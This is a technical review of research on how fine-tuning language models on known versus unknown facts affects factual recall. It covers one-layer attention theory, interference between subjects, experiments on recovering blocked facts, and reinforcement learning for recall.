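Their proof needs another condition to rule out ties. Suppose Ilves was born in Tartu and died in Tallinn, and someone else was born in Tallinn. Tallinn is then an answer for both "Ilves" and "born-in", so it also scores 1 and ties with Tartu. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) avoids this problem in a related theory by assuming that different relations never share answers.

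### Fact salience

Ghosal and colleagues define the salience of a fact as:

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀW_Vφ(s)

This is a single entry of the value matrix, the right answer's score from the subject token alone. It measures how strongly the weights link "Ilves" to "Tartu". This link matters most because the model has not seen "birthplace?" before fine-tuning, so it has to rely on what it has stored under "Ilves".

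High salience doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the output depends on how the candidate answers' scores compare. If "Ilves" gives 3 points to Tartu and 4 to Tallinn, the model may still answer Tallinn.

Theorem 4.6 connects salience to pretraining. If a fact appears n times in one pass through the data, and each training step has size ε (the learning rate), then:

S ≥ c n ε

where c is a positive constant. Each appearance of the fact raises its entry in the value matrix. Each time the subject appears with a different answer, the entry falls slightly, because training on one answer makes the others less probable. The theorem therefore requires that the subject doesn't appear too many times more often than the fact. It may guarantee nothing about an obscure fact whose subject is famous.

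The theorem sets only a minimum for salience, so it doesn't prove that rare facts have low salience. The same training rule does imply this if the value matrix starts at zero, because each appearance of the subject with the answer can raise the entry by at most ε, and n appearances can't raise it above nε. In this model, the number of times a fact appears is therefore a good guide to its salience.

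### How a stored fact loses its influence

Suppose "birthplace?" gives its highest score to Tallinn, d points more than it gives to Tartu. If the model pays too little attention to "Ilves", it will answer Tallinn. The appendix shows that this happens whenever:

α S ≤ (1 − α) d, or equivalently α ≤ d / (S + d)

The main text gives the limit as d/S, which leaves out the attention on the question token. The derivation assumes that no score is negative.

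For example, let "Ilves" give 3 points to Tartu and none to Tallinn, and let "birthplace?" give 1 point to Tallinn and none to Tartu. With equal attention, Tartu wins by 1.5 to 0.5. If the attention on "Ilves" falls to 20%, Tallinn wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The value matrix is the same in both cases, so it still contains the fact.

The limit here is 25%. It would be 10% if the salience were 9, and 50% if the salience were 1. The model can therefore still recall strongly stored facts after a large shift of attention that suppresses weakly stored ones. This fits the PopQA result that the choice of training data made little difference to accuracy on the most popular test questions and more difference on the rest.

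Theorem 4.2 states the general result. If a model answers every question correctly with equal attention, then under mild assumptions some other setting of W_KQ will make it answer some questions wrongly, with W_V unchanged. The affected facts are those whose answer isn't the one the question token alone scores highest. If that highest-scoring answer is Tallinn, the model can ignore the subject and still be right about everyone born in Tallinn.

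The theorem proves only that a harmful setting exists. Whether fine-tuning leads to that setting depends on the training examples.

### Why one example affects every subject

When the model trains on an example, it adjusts W_KQ to give more attention to whichever token is more useful for predicting the answer. Ghosal and colleagues measure this usefulness with two quantities, written here with q for the question token:

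s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀW_Vφ(s)

q_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀW_Vφ(q)

Here f lists the probability the model currently assigns to each token. Each quantity is a token's score for the right answer minus its average score across all answers, with the average weighted by f. A token has high relevance if it would raise the right answer above the model's current guesses.

The change in W_KQ is proportional to:

(s_rel − q_rel) × (φ(s)φ(q)ᵀ − φ(q)φ(q)ᵀ)

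The second bracket changes two entries of the matrix by equal and opposite amounts. One entry sets how much attention goes to "Ilves" in a birthplace question, and the model uses it only in questions about Ilves. The other sets how much attention goes to "birthplace?" itself, and the model uses it in every birthplace question.

Training therefore lowers the attention on all subjects in questions of that type if s_rel is smaller than q_rel, and raises it if s_rel is larger (Theorem 4.5). This includes subjects that never appear in the fine-tuning data.

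The attention on a subject depends on the gap between the two entries, and it is 50% when they are equal. An example that pushes attention away from Ilves by a step of size t changes the gap by 2t for Ilves and by t for every other subject. Each step is tiny, but thousands of examples change the same shared entry. If they raise it by 2 in total, the attention on a subject outside the training data falls from 50% to 12%.

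By the same reasoning, a few well-stored facts could offset the harm from poorly stored ones, because the two kinds change the shared entry in opposite directions. Ghosal and colleagues use this to explain why training on a random half of the questions worked almost as well as training on the popular half.

When the one-layer model was trained numerically, its attention on the subject fell to 0 during fine-tuning and accuracy dropped steeply, so the model can reach the extreme case in practice.

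### Which facts push attention towards the subject most

Theorem 4.5 gives the direction of the push from each training example but doesn't compare the sizes of these pushes. The following example, which isn't from the paper, compares them for a question with only two possible answers.

Let the question token score the right answer 1 point higher than the wrong one, and let the subject score it D points higher. D is large for a strongly stored fact and 0 for a fact that the model hasn't stored at all. With equal attention, the right answer leads by (D + 1)/2 points, so its probability is:

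p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D + 1)/2))

Each token's relevance is its own lead multiplied by 1 − p. The push towards the subject, s_rel − q_rel, is therefore:

(1 − p)(D − 1)

The first factor is how much probability the model still gives to the wrong answer, which is almost zero for a fact that the model knows perfectly. The second factor is how much more the subject helps than the question token does, which is negative for a fact that the model hardly knows.

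The table also covers the opposite case, in which the question token favours the wrong answer by 1 point. The probability then depends on (D − 1)/2, and the push is (1 − p)(D + 1).

| D | Probability of right answer, generic guess right | Push towards subject, generic guess right | Probability of right answer, generic guess wrong | Push towards subject, generic guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
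| 0 | 62% | −0.38 | 38% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.18 | 62% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.24 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.23 | 82% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.08 | 97% | 0.26 |

When the generic guess is right, training on a fact the model hasn't stored weakens attention to the subject, and training on a fact it knows very well hardly changes it. Training on facts in between strengthens it most. This could explain why MaybeKnown facts made better training data than HighlyKnown ones in the PaLM 2 experiment. Training on HighlyKnown facts would do little harm, but also little to strengthen attention to the subject.

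Ghosal and colleagues prove the sign of the push but not the peak. The peak could explain the advantage of partly known facts, but nobody has shown that it does. The values of D also don't correspond to SliCK categories. In the left half of the table, the model's greedy answer is right in every row, even when D is 0, because the guess happens to be right.

The right half of the table shows that poorly stored facts aren't always harmful. If the generic guess is wrong, even a fact that the model hasn't stored pushes attention towards the subject, because the question token is misleading. The push is much larger than in the left half. In this model, then, the best training facts are partly known ones with unusual answers.

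The left half resembles the controlled PopQA test, in which every training answer was the most common one for its relation. The PaLM 2 and Llama training sets had a wider range of answers, so more of their unknown facts would have belonged in the right half. Unknown facts could still do harm there if the subject token favours a wrong answer. With D = −2, the push is −1.87 when the generic guess is right and −0.82 when it is wrong. A model may well associate an obscure person with a wrong answer, for example because the person's name resembles someone else's.

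The example also holds the scores fixed, but they change during fine-tuning. Each time the model trains on a question whose answer is "USA", the question token's score for "USA" rises, so the subject has to be more informative to compete with it. If the question token's lead for the right answer grows from 1 to 3, a fact with D = 2 goes from pushing attention towards the subject (0.18) to pushing it away (−0.08). Repeated training on one common answer could therefore make even moderately well-stored facts harmful to train on.

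### From one layer to a real language model

Several of the theory's assumptions don't hold in a real model. A name or an answer often takes several tokens. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a single example can affect all subjects only if the last token of the prompt isn't specific to the subject. In a model with many layers, the early layers can copy information about Ilves into later tokens, so the last token's representation may depend on the subject.

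The one-layer model also can't explain why fine-tuning on one type of question affects answers to other types, as it did in both the PaLM 2 and Llama experiments. Its shared entry belongs to a single question token, so training on birthplaces wouldn't change its answers about company founders. Real questions share words and punctuation, which could let the effect spread, but the theory doesn't include this overlap.

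To test whether the prediction still holds, Ghosal and colleagues measured attention in Llama-7B after fine-tuning it on the popular or the obscure half of the controlled PopQA questions. For each attention head (one of the attention mechanisms that work in parallel in each layer), they took the highest attention from the last token of the prompt to any token in the subject's name. They averaged this over the heads in each layer and over the test questions.

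After the first few layers, the model trained on the obscure half attended clearly less to the subject than the model trained on the popular half. Attention maps for individual questions showed the same difference. Both training sets had the same relations and answers, so those don't explain the difference.

This agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation. It compares two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether training on popular facts raised attention above the base model's level or training on obscure facts lowered it. An attention weight also doesn't show what information passes between tokens. And because the researchers compared only two broad halves, they couldn't tell whether attention is highest after training on partly known facts.

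### Later evidence that attention matters

Nichani and colleagues provide some support for the idea that a model learns the generic guess easily. They prove that a simplified attention model, trained from scratch, goes through what they call a "hallucination" stage, in which its answers depend only on the relation and not on the subject.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed something similar in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented biographies. The model first learned how common each answer was, while paying less attention to people's names. Attention to names rose later, before the model began to recall facts about individuals. Both results concern initial training, not fine-tuning, but they show that models can readily arrive at ignoring the subject early in training.

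Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest follow-up to the Llama measurements in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people by further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions. In one version, the model already knew all the facts in the fine-tuning data. In the others, they replaced the facts for one of the four attributes with facts about the remaining people, whom the model had never seen.

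Training on unknown birth years cut accuracy on known ones from 54.9% to 25.2%, and accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at least half. As the share of unknown facts rose, both accuracy and attention to people's names fell. The researchers found the same pattern with real facts from EntityQuestions, and similar results in other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

To test for more than correlation, they penalized changes in the output of the attention layers during fine-tuning in one experiment. This substantially reduced the loss of accuracy for the attribute with unknown facts and on a separate test of real facts. On the real facts, however, attention on names fell even further than without the penalty.

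So accuracy and attention moved in opposite directions on that test. Dang and colleagues explain that the penalty also blocks the rise in attention that training on known facts normally brings. When they applied it to a training set of only known facts, attention was 9.2% lower and accuracy 3.7% lower than without it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the improved accuracy on the real facts. The penalty limits everything that the attention layers pass on, not only how much weight they give to names, so it may have helped in another way.

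Their results on how errors spread help fill the gap in the one-layer theory. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested it on variants of those questions about known people. The table shows how much accuracy fell compared with training on known people.

| Test question | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same question as in training | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
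| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

Similarity in wording mattered far more than similarity in meaning. For example, asking whether someone's birth year is even is worded much like asking whether it is odd, but has the opposite answer. The one-layer theory would predict this if questions shared some tokens, because the shift of attention would carry over to other questions with those tokens.

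### Evidence that attention isn't the main cause

The one-layer theory leaves out a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately and appear to store many of the model's facts. Other experiments suggest that most of the damage from fine-tuning on unknown facts happens outside the attention layers.

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, updating only some of its parameters. They then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

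| Parameters that could change | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no Unknown facts in training | – | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers lowered accuracy almost as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Accuracy stayed high when only the attention layers were trained, which is evidence against the idea that unknown facts do their harm mainly by changing the attention parameters. Updating only the query matrices gave a held-out accuracy of 90.1%, and updating only the key matrices gave 92.7%. These two sets of matrices together play the role of W_KQ.

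This is strong evidence about unknown facts in this model, but not a decisive test of the theory. The held-out facts were all HighlyKnown, and Theorem 4.2 implies that such facts are the hardest to suppress. Half the training facts were also HighlyKnown, which could have offset some of the harm. Changes in the feed-forward layers can also alter attention indirectly, by changing the representations that later attention layers receive. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention parameters no longer prevented the damage, and only training a single type of attention matrix did.

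Zucchet and colleagues tested the attention explanation more directly. After their model had learned about 64,000 invented people, they fine-tuned it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its accuracy on the original people, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They also reproduced the loss in a small network without attention, which had learned to match 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. Learning new facts can therefore damage recall of old ones without disrupting attention.

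They also fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining. This is closer to the case Ghosal and colleagues analysed, because the model had already seen the facts. Accuracy didn't collapse, and for the rarer people it rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Two differences limit the comparison between this result and the claim it seems to contradict, that weakly stored facts make bad training data. First, the 70% includes people in the fine-tuning data, so it partly measures how well the model learned its training examples. Second, the fine-tuning text consisted of biographies like those in pretraining, so the model didn't have to learn how to respond to a new question token, which is the step that goes wrong in the one-layer theory.

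Kaplan and colleagues explain the damage by interference between similar subjects, and they give a mathematical account of it. They also treat stored facts as a matrix that links each subject's vector to an answer, but they allow the vectors to overlap. Training on a new fact about subject j then changes the scores for an existing subject h by an amount proportional to:

(effect on the answer's score) × (overlap between the vectors of j and h)

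In the model Ghosal and colleagues analysed, different subjects' vectors never overlap, so this kind of interference can't occur. Real models can't avoid overlap so easily. Nichani and colleagues note that a d × d matrix can store only d facts if the vectors don't overlap, but roughly d² if they point in random directions.

The overlap theory also predicts that a model will more easily forget a fact if the right answer has only a small lead over its closest competitor. That fits the larger losses Kaplan and colleagues found for MaybeKnown facts. But the theory doesn't explain why training on MaybeKnown facts should work better than training on HighlyKnown ones, since neither set requires the model to store much that is new.

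Interference between subjects seems the better explanation for what happens when a model learns new facts, but a shift of attention could still affect how well it learns to answer questions from facts it already has. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model, one on HighlyKnown facts and the other on MaybeKnown facts with matched answers, then comparing their attention on subjects in held-out questions. If the peak in the worked example also occurs in real models, that attention should be higher after training on MaybeKnown facts.

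## Whether fine-tuning erases facts or makes them harder to reach

A model fine-tuned on unknown facts gets some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. It may have lost the old facts, or it may still store them in its parameters but no longer use them to answer. The one-layer theory describes the second case, where attention moves away from a subject but the facts about it stay in the value matrix. *InstructReplay* (2026) similarly interprets earlier research as showing that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds rather than a loss of capability.

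If fine-tuning mainly changes how easily a model can retrieve facts it has already learned, researchers should be able to recover facts that a badly tuned model gets wrong without teaching it those facts again. A model should also be able to learn how to retrieve facts separately from learning the facts themselves.

### How to tell a lost fact from a blocked one

Suppose a model gives Marta Ilves's birthplace as Tartu before fine-tuning and as Tallinn afterwards. Researchers then add solved questions about other people to the prompt, train the model further on other people's facts, or edit its internal state, without supplying any information about Ilves. If the answer returns to Tartu, the fact was still in the parameters, unless the model guessed it by chance.

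Further training is a fair test only if it leaves out the facts being tested, because training on a fact helps the model retain it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tracked 43 identifier codes that their model knew before fine-tuning. The model lost the codes included in the training data at about a tenth the rate of those left out.

A failed attempt to recover a fact is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another method might have worked. When recovery fails, relearning speed gives some evidence of whether the knowledge survives. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar and then stopped using some of its rules during fine-tuning. At first, the network relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than an untrained network learned them, so some trace had survived. After much longer fine-tuning, this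 advantage disappeared, which suggests that the network had by then lost the rules. Grammar rules may not behave like facts, however.

Recall can also return without any attempt to restore it. In a controlled experiment in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model trained only on new facts stopped recalling old ones, then began to recall them again as training on the same new facts continued. The model must therefore have retained the old facts while it could not recall them. Recall later declined again, more slowly. When the researchers changed where the new answers lay in the model's internal space, recall of the old facts declined steadily instead of dropping and recovering.

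Recovering a fact with a helpful prompt doesn't show that fine-tuning left the memory undamaged. The prompt may make the correct answer more probable than its alternatives, even though the model would have given that answer without help before fine-tuning.

### Recovering facts with a better prompt

*From Parameters to Prompts* tests whether prompting can recover facts after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 28,337 known facts from EntityQuestions and another on the same number of unknown facts. They then asked both copies 2,000 held-out questions.

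In some tests, the prompt included four solved questions. In others, each solved question also came with a short analysis of its subject, written by GPT-4o, so that the fine-tuned model would write a similar analysis before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Early stopping: unknown facts | Early stopping: known facts | Gap | Convergence: unknown facts | Convergence: known facts | Gap |
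|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 28.25 | 40.30 | 12.05 | 24.80 | 38.50 | 13.70 |
| Four examples the model didn't know | 36.60 | 41.45 | 4.85 | 29.60 | 39.55 | 9.95 |
| Four examples it knew | 39.10 | 41.75 | 2.65 | 32.10 | 39.90 | 7.80 |
| Four examples it knew, with reasoning | 41.55 | 43.45 | 1.90 | 38.95 | 42.20 | 3.25 |

The examples are about other subjects, so they can't supply the missing answers. With reasoning, the model trained to convergence on unknown facts scored slightly higher than the model trained on known facts did without any help. Most of the extra correct answers must have come from the model's parameters, although the examples may have improved its guesses or shown how detailed an answer should be.

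Longer training made the facts harder to recover. Examples of known facts closed 78% of the gap at early stopping but only 43% at convergence. Reasoning also closed much of the gap, perhaps because it leads the model away from the direct answering it practised in fine-tuning. When GPT-4o reworded the questions to a minor, moderate or radical degree, accuracy fell and the gap stayed large.

The reported recovery is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. They also don't report the base model's score with the same prompts. A score of 42% would mean that fine-tuning on unknown facts erased almost nothing, while 50% would mean that both fine-tuned models had lost facts that the prompt couldn't recover.

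Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On PopQA, the Llama model trained on unknown facts trailed by 5.5 points at early stopping, but led by 1.1 points when given examples with reasoning. On MMLU, the examples widened Llama's gap from 2.6 points to 12.8 but narrowed Mistral's from 7.5 to 3.1. Llama's two MMLU scores rose by 20 and 30 points, so the original scores probably reflected trouble with the multiple-choice format as much as missing knowledge.

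The researchers also tested the models trained on EntityQuestions with a broad set of MMLU questions. Llama scored 66.1% after training on unknown facts and 67.1% after training on known ones, so the damage did not affect everything the model knew. This result is expected whether the damage comes from blocked retrieval or from interference between similar facts.

In another test, the researchers made unfamiliar questions from facts that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct already knew by inserting the characters "$&" into the names. After fine-tuning on 2,000 such questions, the model correctly answered 44.7% of new questions with altered names. When prompted to remove the stray characters and think step by step, it correctly answered 84.1%, close to the 86.7% for a model trained and tested on normal names. The facts had clearly survived, but this is an easy case because removing the characters undoes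 the change the researchers had made to the questions.

The paper explains recovery with a graph in which fine-tuning adds links between subjects and answers, and a prompt adds temporary ones. It proves that prompting narrows the gap between the model trained on known facts and the one trained on unknown facts, but the proof assumes that the prompt's links overlap more with those of the model trained on known facts. This is nearly the same as assuming that the prompt helps the one trained on unknown facts more, so the experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

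### Restoring recall with other people's facts

Dang and colleagues tried to restore recall by further training, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and the invented people described earlier. Of the roughly 2,000 people the model had learned about before fine-tuning, they reserved 1,000 for testing.

The researchers tested a method they call KnownPatch, which fine-tunes a model first on unknown facts and then on known facts. The known facts made up 5%, 10% or 20% of all the fine-tuning data. As a control, they trained another model on the same data in random order.

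With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. On real facts from EntityQuestions, it was slightly higher. Even with 5%, KnownPatch did much better than the control. None of the test people appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't have relearned their birth years or universities from the added examples.

Accuracy also improved substantially on an attribute that the added facts left out, so a model could recall birth years better after practising only death years, universities and subjects of study. This is the best evidence in these studies that facts can survive training on unknown ones. Dang and colleagues link the improvement to higher attention on people's names. However, some of the facts may have become accessible for the first time rather than been recovered, because this model had never practised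 answering questions with facts it knew.

They also varied how many facts of a given type, such as birth years, were unknown. One version of the training data kept the remaining known facts of that type, and another left them out. Both versions contained the same unknown facts. When the training data included the known facts, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated, but without them it fell sharply even when the researchers had replaced only a small share of the original facts.

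The damage differed even though the number of unknown facts was the same. If unknown facts did harm only by overwriting old ones, their number should largely determine the damage. A few unknown facts can evidently do a lot of harm when they are the only fine-tuning examples for a type of question. Training on the known facts may also have protected the model by reinforcing similar facts, so the comparison doesn't entirely rule out overwriting.

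The damage also depended on the type of question. Training on unknown birth years more than halved accuracy on test people's birth years, but accuracy on the same people's death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%, so the training hadn't simply erased the model's information about those people. However, the same training also included known death years, which would have helped preserve accuracy on death years.

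In a further experiment, the researchers continued pretraining the model on text made of questions and answers, then tested each question with five prompts, each containing five solved examples. They counted an answer as known if any of the five attempts was right. The table shows how far recall can fall. It compares accuracy on birth years after training on text with birth years the model already knew and after training on text with birth years it didn't know.

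| Training conditions | Known birth years | Unknown birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| One example per update instead of 16 | 41.9% | 1.9% |
| Ten times as much data | 81.7% | 13.0% |

A score of 1.9% is no better than guessing, since five random guesses among the 181 possible birth years would include the right one almost 3% of the time. Solved examples did not help here, although they had recovered a lot of accuracy in *From Parameters to Prompts*. The same model still answered 46.3% of questions about death years correctly, close to the 47.7% of the model trained on known facts. The training may have erased the birth years, or only made them too hard to reach for examples to recover them. Adding known facts at the end of this training would have helped to show which.

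### The case for calling it forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues call the same kind of error factual forgetting. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them all.

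To limit the interference between similar subjects that they blame for the fall, they tested a remedy called self-distillation:

1. Train the model for one epoch on the known facts, so that it learns to answer questions.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model.
3. Continue training on both known and unknown facts, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities move away from those of the copy.

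The quantity that training minimises is:

L = (error on the training answers) + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ model)

Here KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The researchers set λ to 1. The table compares self-distillation with methods that instead limit changes to the parameters.

| Method | Held-out known facts | Unknown training facts learned |
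|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all parameters) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the earlier parameters | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects parameters judged important) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation preserved most of the old facts with almost no loss of new ones, so the model had room for both. Partly known facts benefited slightly more, with accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts ending at about 58%, compared with 43% after ordinary fine-tuning. The effect on HighlyKnown facts was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where self-distillation kept accuracy at about 95% instead of 85–86%.

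The researchers found a smaller effect with ordinary training data. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 factual questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to 79.5%. With self-distillation, it finished at 85.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made some facts easier to produce before it began to reduce accuracy, although the final score is only about six questions below where it started.

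Self-distillation is a way to prevent the errors during training, so it doesn't show whether an already damaged model still stores the facts. Kaplan's team acknowledge that some of the errors may come from worse recall rather than lost facts.

Measurements inside the model give some support to the idea that fine-tuning damages stored facts rather than only making them harder to reach. After training on 10,000 invented places with realistic names, the vectors representing held-out subjects drifted by about 11%, on a scale based on the angle between old and new vectors. The drift was about 5% when the places had random codes for names, or when they had realistic names and training included self-distillation. The vectors also moved relative to one another, not just all together.

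*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* attributes recoverable forgetting to old memories moving together, which hides them all in the same way and lets a single correction restore them. Memories that have moved apart have no such common correction. By that criterion, the changes Kaplan's team measured look closer to loss, but the two studies used different measures, and neither tested recovery in the other's models.

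The interference theory doesn't settle whether fine-tuning erases facts or makes them harder to reach. Suppose a model asked which country Milan is in gives Italy 5 points and Greece 3, and training on invented Greek cities adds 3 points to Greece. The model now answers Greece, by 6 points to 5, even though Italy still has its 5 points. Training on the new facts may also lower Italy's score, but the theory doesn't include a process that specifically removes the old fact.

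A prompt that favours Italy by just over a point would restore the right answer in this example. With enough interference from new facts, perhaps no prompt could. "Forgetting" can therefore mean anything from the right answer scoring slightly below one wrong answer to a fact that nobody can distinguish from noise.

### Learning to retrieve facts before learning them

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested whether retrieval is a separate skill. Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small base model, and invented pairs of countries and capitals. Training had two stages:

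1. One model saw 1,000 facts in five forms: a statement, a question with its answer, a dialogue, an instruction and a label ("Capital of A: B"). A second model saw the same facts only as statements, with the same total amount of text.
2. Both models received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements ("The capital of X is Y").

The researchers then tested both models on 300 of the new facts with eight different openings. They repeated the experiment with eight random seeds and averaged the results.

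| Opening of the request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

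Both models had learned the new facts almost perfectly, and when prompted with the training wording, they assigned the right answer probabilities that did not differ detectably. But only one of them could ever give the capital when prompted with "- Capital of X:". The difference must come from the first stage, which contained none of these facts.

Training the statement-only model for four times as many steps did not fix this, and its accuracy on "- Capital of X:" was still 0.0%. But when the researchers wrote 1% of the new facts in the five forms, accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 50.8% for the facts the model had seen only as statements. With 5% in the five forms, it rose to 71.8%. The same share of paraphrased statements raised it to only 6.2%.

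The practice facts didn't need to be about capitals, or even correct. The next table shows average accuracy on the two openings that contain "capital of X" and end in a colon.

| First-stage training | Average accuracy on new capitals |
|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.2% |
| Capitals paired with the wrong countries | 68.1% |
| Currencies | 94.4% |
| Correct capitals | 98.5% |

Training on wrong answers helped less than training on right ones, but the training sets also differed in format and length, so the wrong answers may not be the reason. Most of the benefit remained even when every answer was wrong. The model had largely learned to respond to a particular phrasing, and it could then apply that response to facts it had not yet encountered.

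The retrieval skill carried over well to new facts but much less well to new wordings. "- Capital of X:" was a new wording, but it differs from one of the practised forms only by a dash. Accuracy stayed low on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of consecutive tokens with any practised form.

Jang and colleagues then ran the statement-only model on "- Capital of X:". In an early layer, they replaced the model's internal vector at the last token before the answer with the one it produced after "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement cut accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 99.7% to 2.3%. The parameters were the same throughout, so when the model failed, it had stored the capitals but could not access them.

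The replacement vector might have contained the answer, so the researchers tried vectors from other requests. A vector from a request about a different country's capital raised accuracy to 95.1%, and one from a question about currency raised it to 94.6%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The useful information in the vector was therefore mostly about the type of request.

They also shifted the vector during the second stage of training, towards the vectors produced by other forms of request. They kept the training sentences the same and removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% for a random shift. The model's state while it learns a fact therefore affects which requests can retrieve that fact later.

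The results were similar for currencies, populations, founders and birth years, and in three other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on "- Capital of X:" without any practice in the first stage, probably because it had already learned to handle such lists in pretraining. Larger models may need even less practice.

The main experiment also reverses the usual order, in which a model learns facts in pretraining and practises retrieving them in fine-tuning. It shows that learning facts and practising retrieval can be separate, but it does not show how much of ordinary fine-tuning is retrieval practice.

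### When fine-tuning does add facts

Fine-tuning stored new facts in these studies, as it did in the PaLM 2 experiment. The model in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment learned nearly all of its 8,000 Unknown facts. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the model could answer about half of the unknown training questions after three epochs and more than 95% after 20.

Reciting a training answer is weak evidence of knowledge, but Jang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They used invented facts, which the model couldn't have known before, and each appeared only about 11 times in training. The model with practice in five forms could then produce nearly all of them after openings it had never seen in training. However, they mixed the facts into ordinary Wikipedia text and trained the model to predict all of it, which is closer to further pretraining than to fine-tuning on questions and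 answers.

The statement-only model could complete 99.5% of the facts when they were written as statements, but a researcher who tested it only with "- Capital of X:" would conclude that it had learned nothing. Tests with one fixed question format can therefore underestimate how many facts fine-tuning adds and overestimate how many it destroys.

### How far the evidence supports lost access

At least some of the errors after training on unknown facts occur because the model still stores the facts but can no longer reach them. KnownPatch provides the best evidence, because facts about other people improved recall of facts that the fine-tuning data left out. The prompting results support this explanation, and the vector replacements show directly that a small language model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it. These results don't establish that all the old facts survive, and the birth-year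 scores close to chance show that solved examples don't always help the model recall them.

The claim that fine-tuning only teaches a model to produce facts it already has is therefore too general. It fits short training on those facts, but with enough repetition, fine-tuning also stores new facts, which can weaken old ones, block access to them, or both.

None of these experiments compared MaybeKnown and HighlyKnown facts as training sets, so they don't explain why MaybeKnown facts made better training data. If retrieval is a skill that transfers between facts, partly known facts might give more useful practice at it. The experiment proposed at the end of the last section, with one copy of a model fine-tuned on each category, could also test this if researchers gave the base model and both copies the same varied prompts. If the copies differed in accuracy on bare questions but matched each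 other and the base model with the best prompts, the choice of training facts would mainly have changed how easily the model could retrieve what it knew.

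## Reinforcement learning on facts a model seldom produces

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model the answer to every training question, whether or not the model could have produced it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers the question itself, a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a 2026 experiment that used RL to improve factual recall, the most useful training facts were ones the model had never got right in 128 attempts. Training on such facts gave the worst results in supervised fine-tuning.

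RL can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. How much RL can improve factual accuracy therefore depends on how many facts the model has stored but seldom or never produces.

### How many stored facts models fail to produce

Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it after reading the passage that leads up to it. The strongest of the 13 models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly and 11–12% even when they could reason first.

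The test for encoding was easier to pass than the test for recall, because a model could pass it by either completing a sentence or answering a question. To pass the recall test, a model had to answer all four questions correctly, including two reversed ones that asked for the subject instead of the object. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on the ordinary questions and 74% on the reversed ones. Part of the gap between encoding and recall therefore comes from reversed questions, which most fine-tuning experiments don't include.

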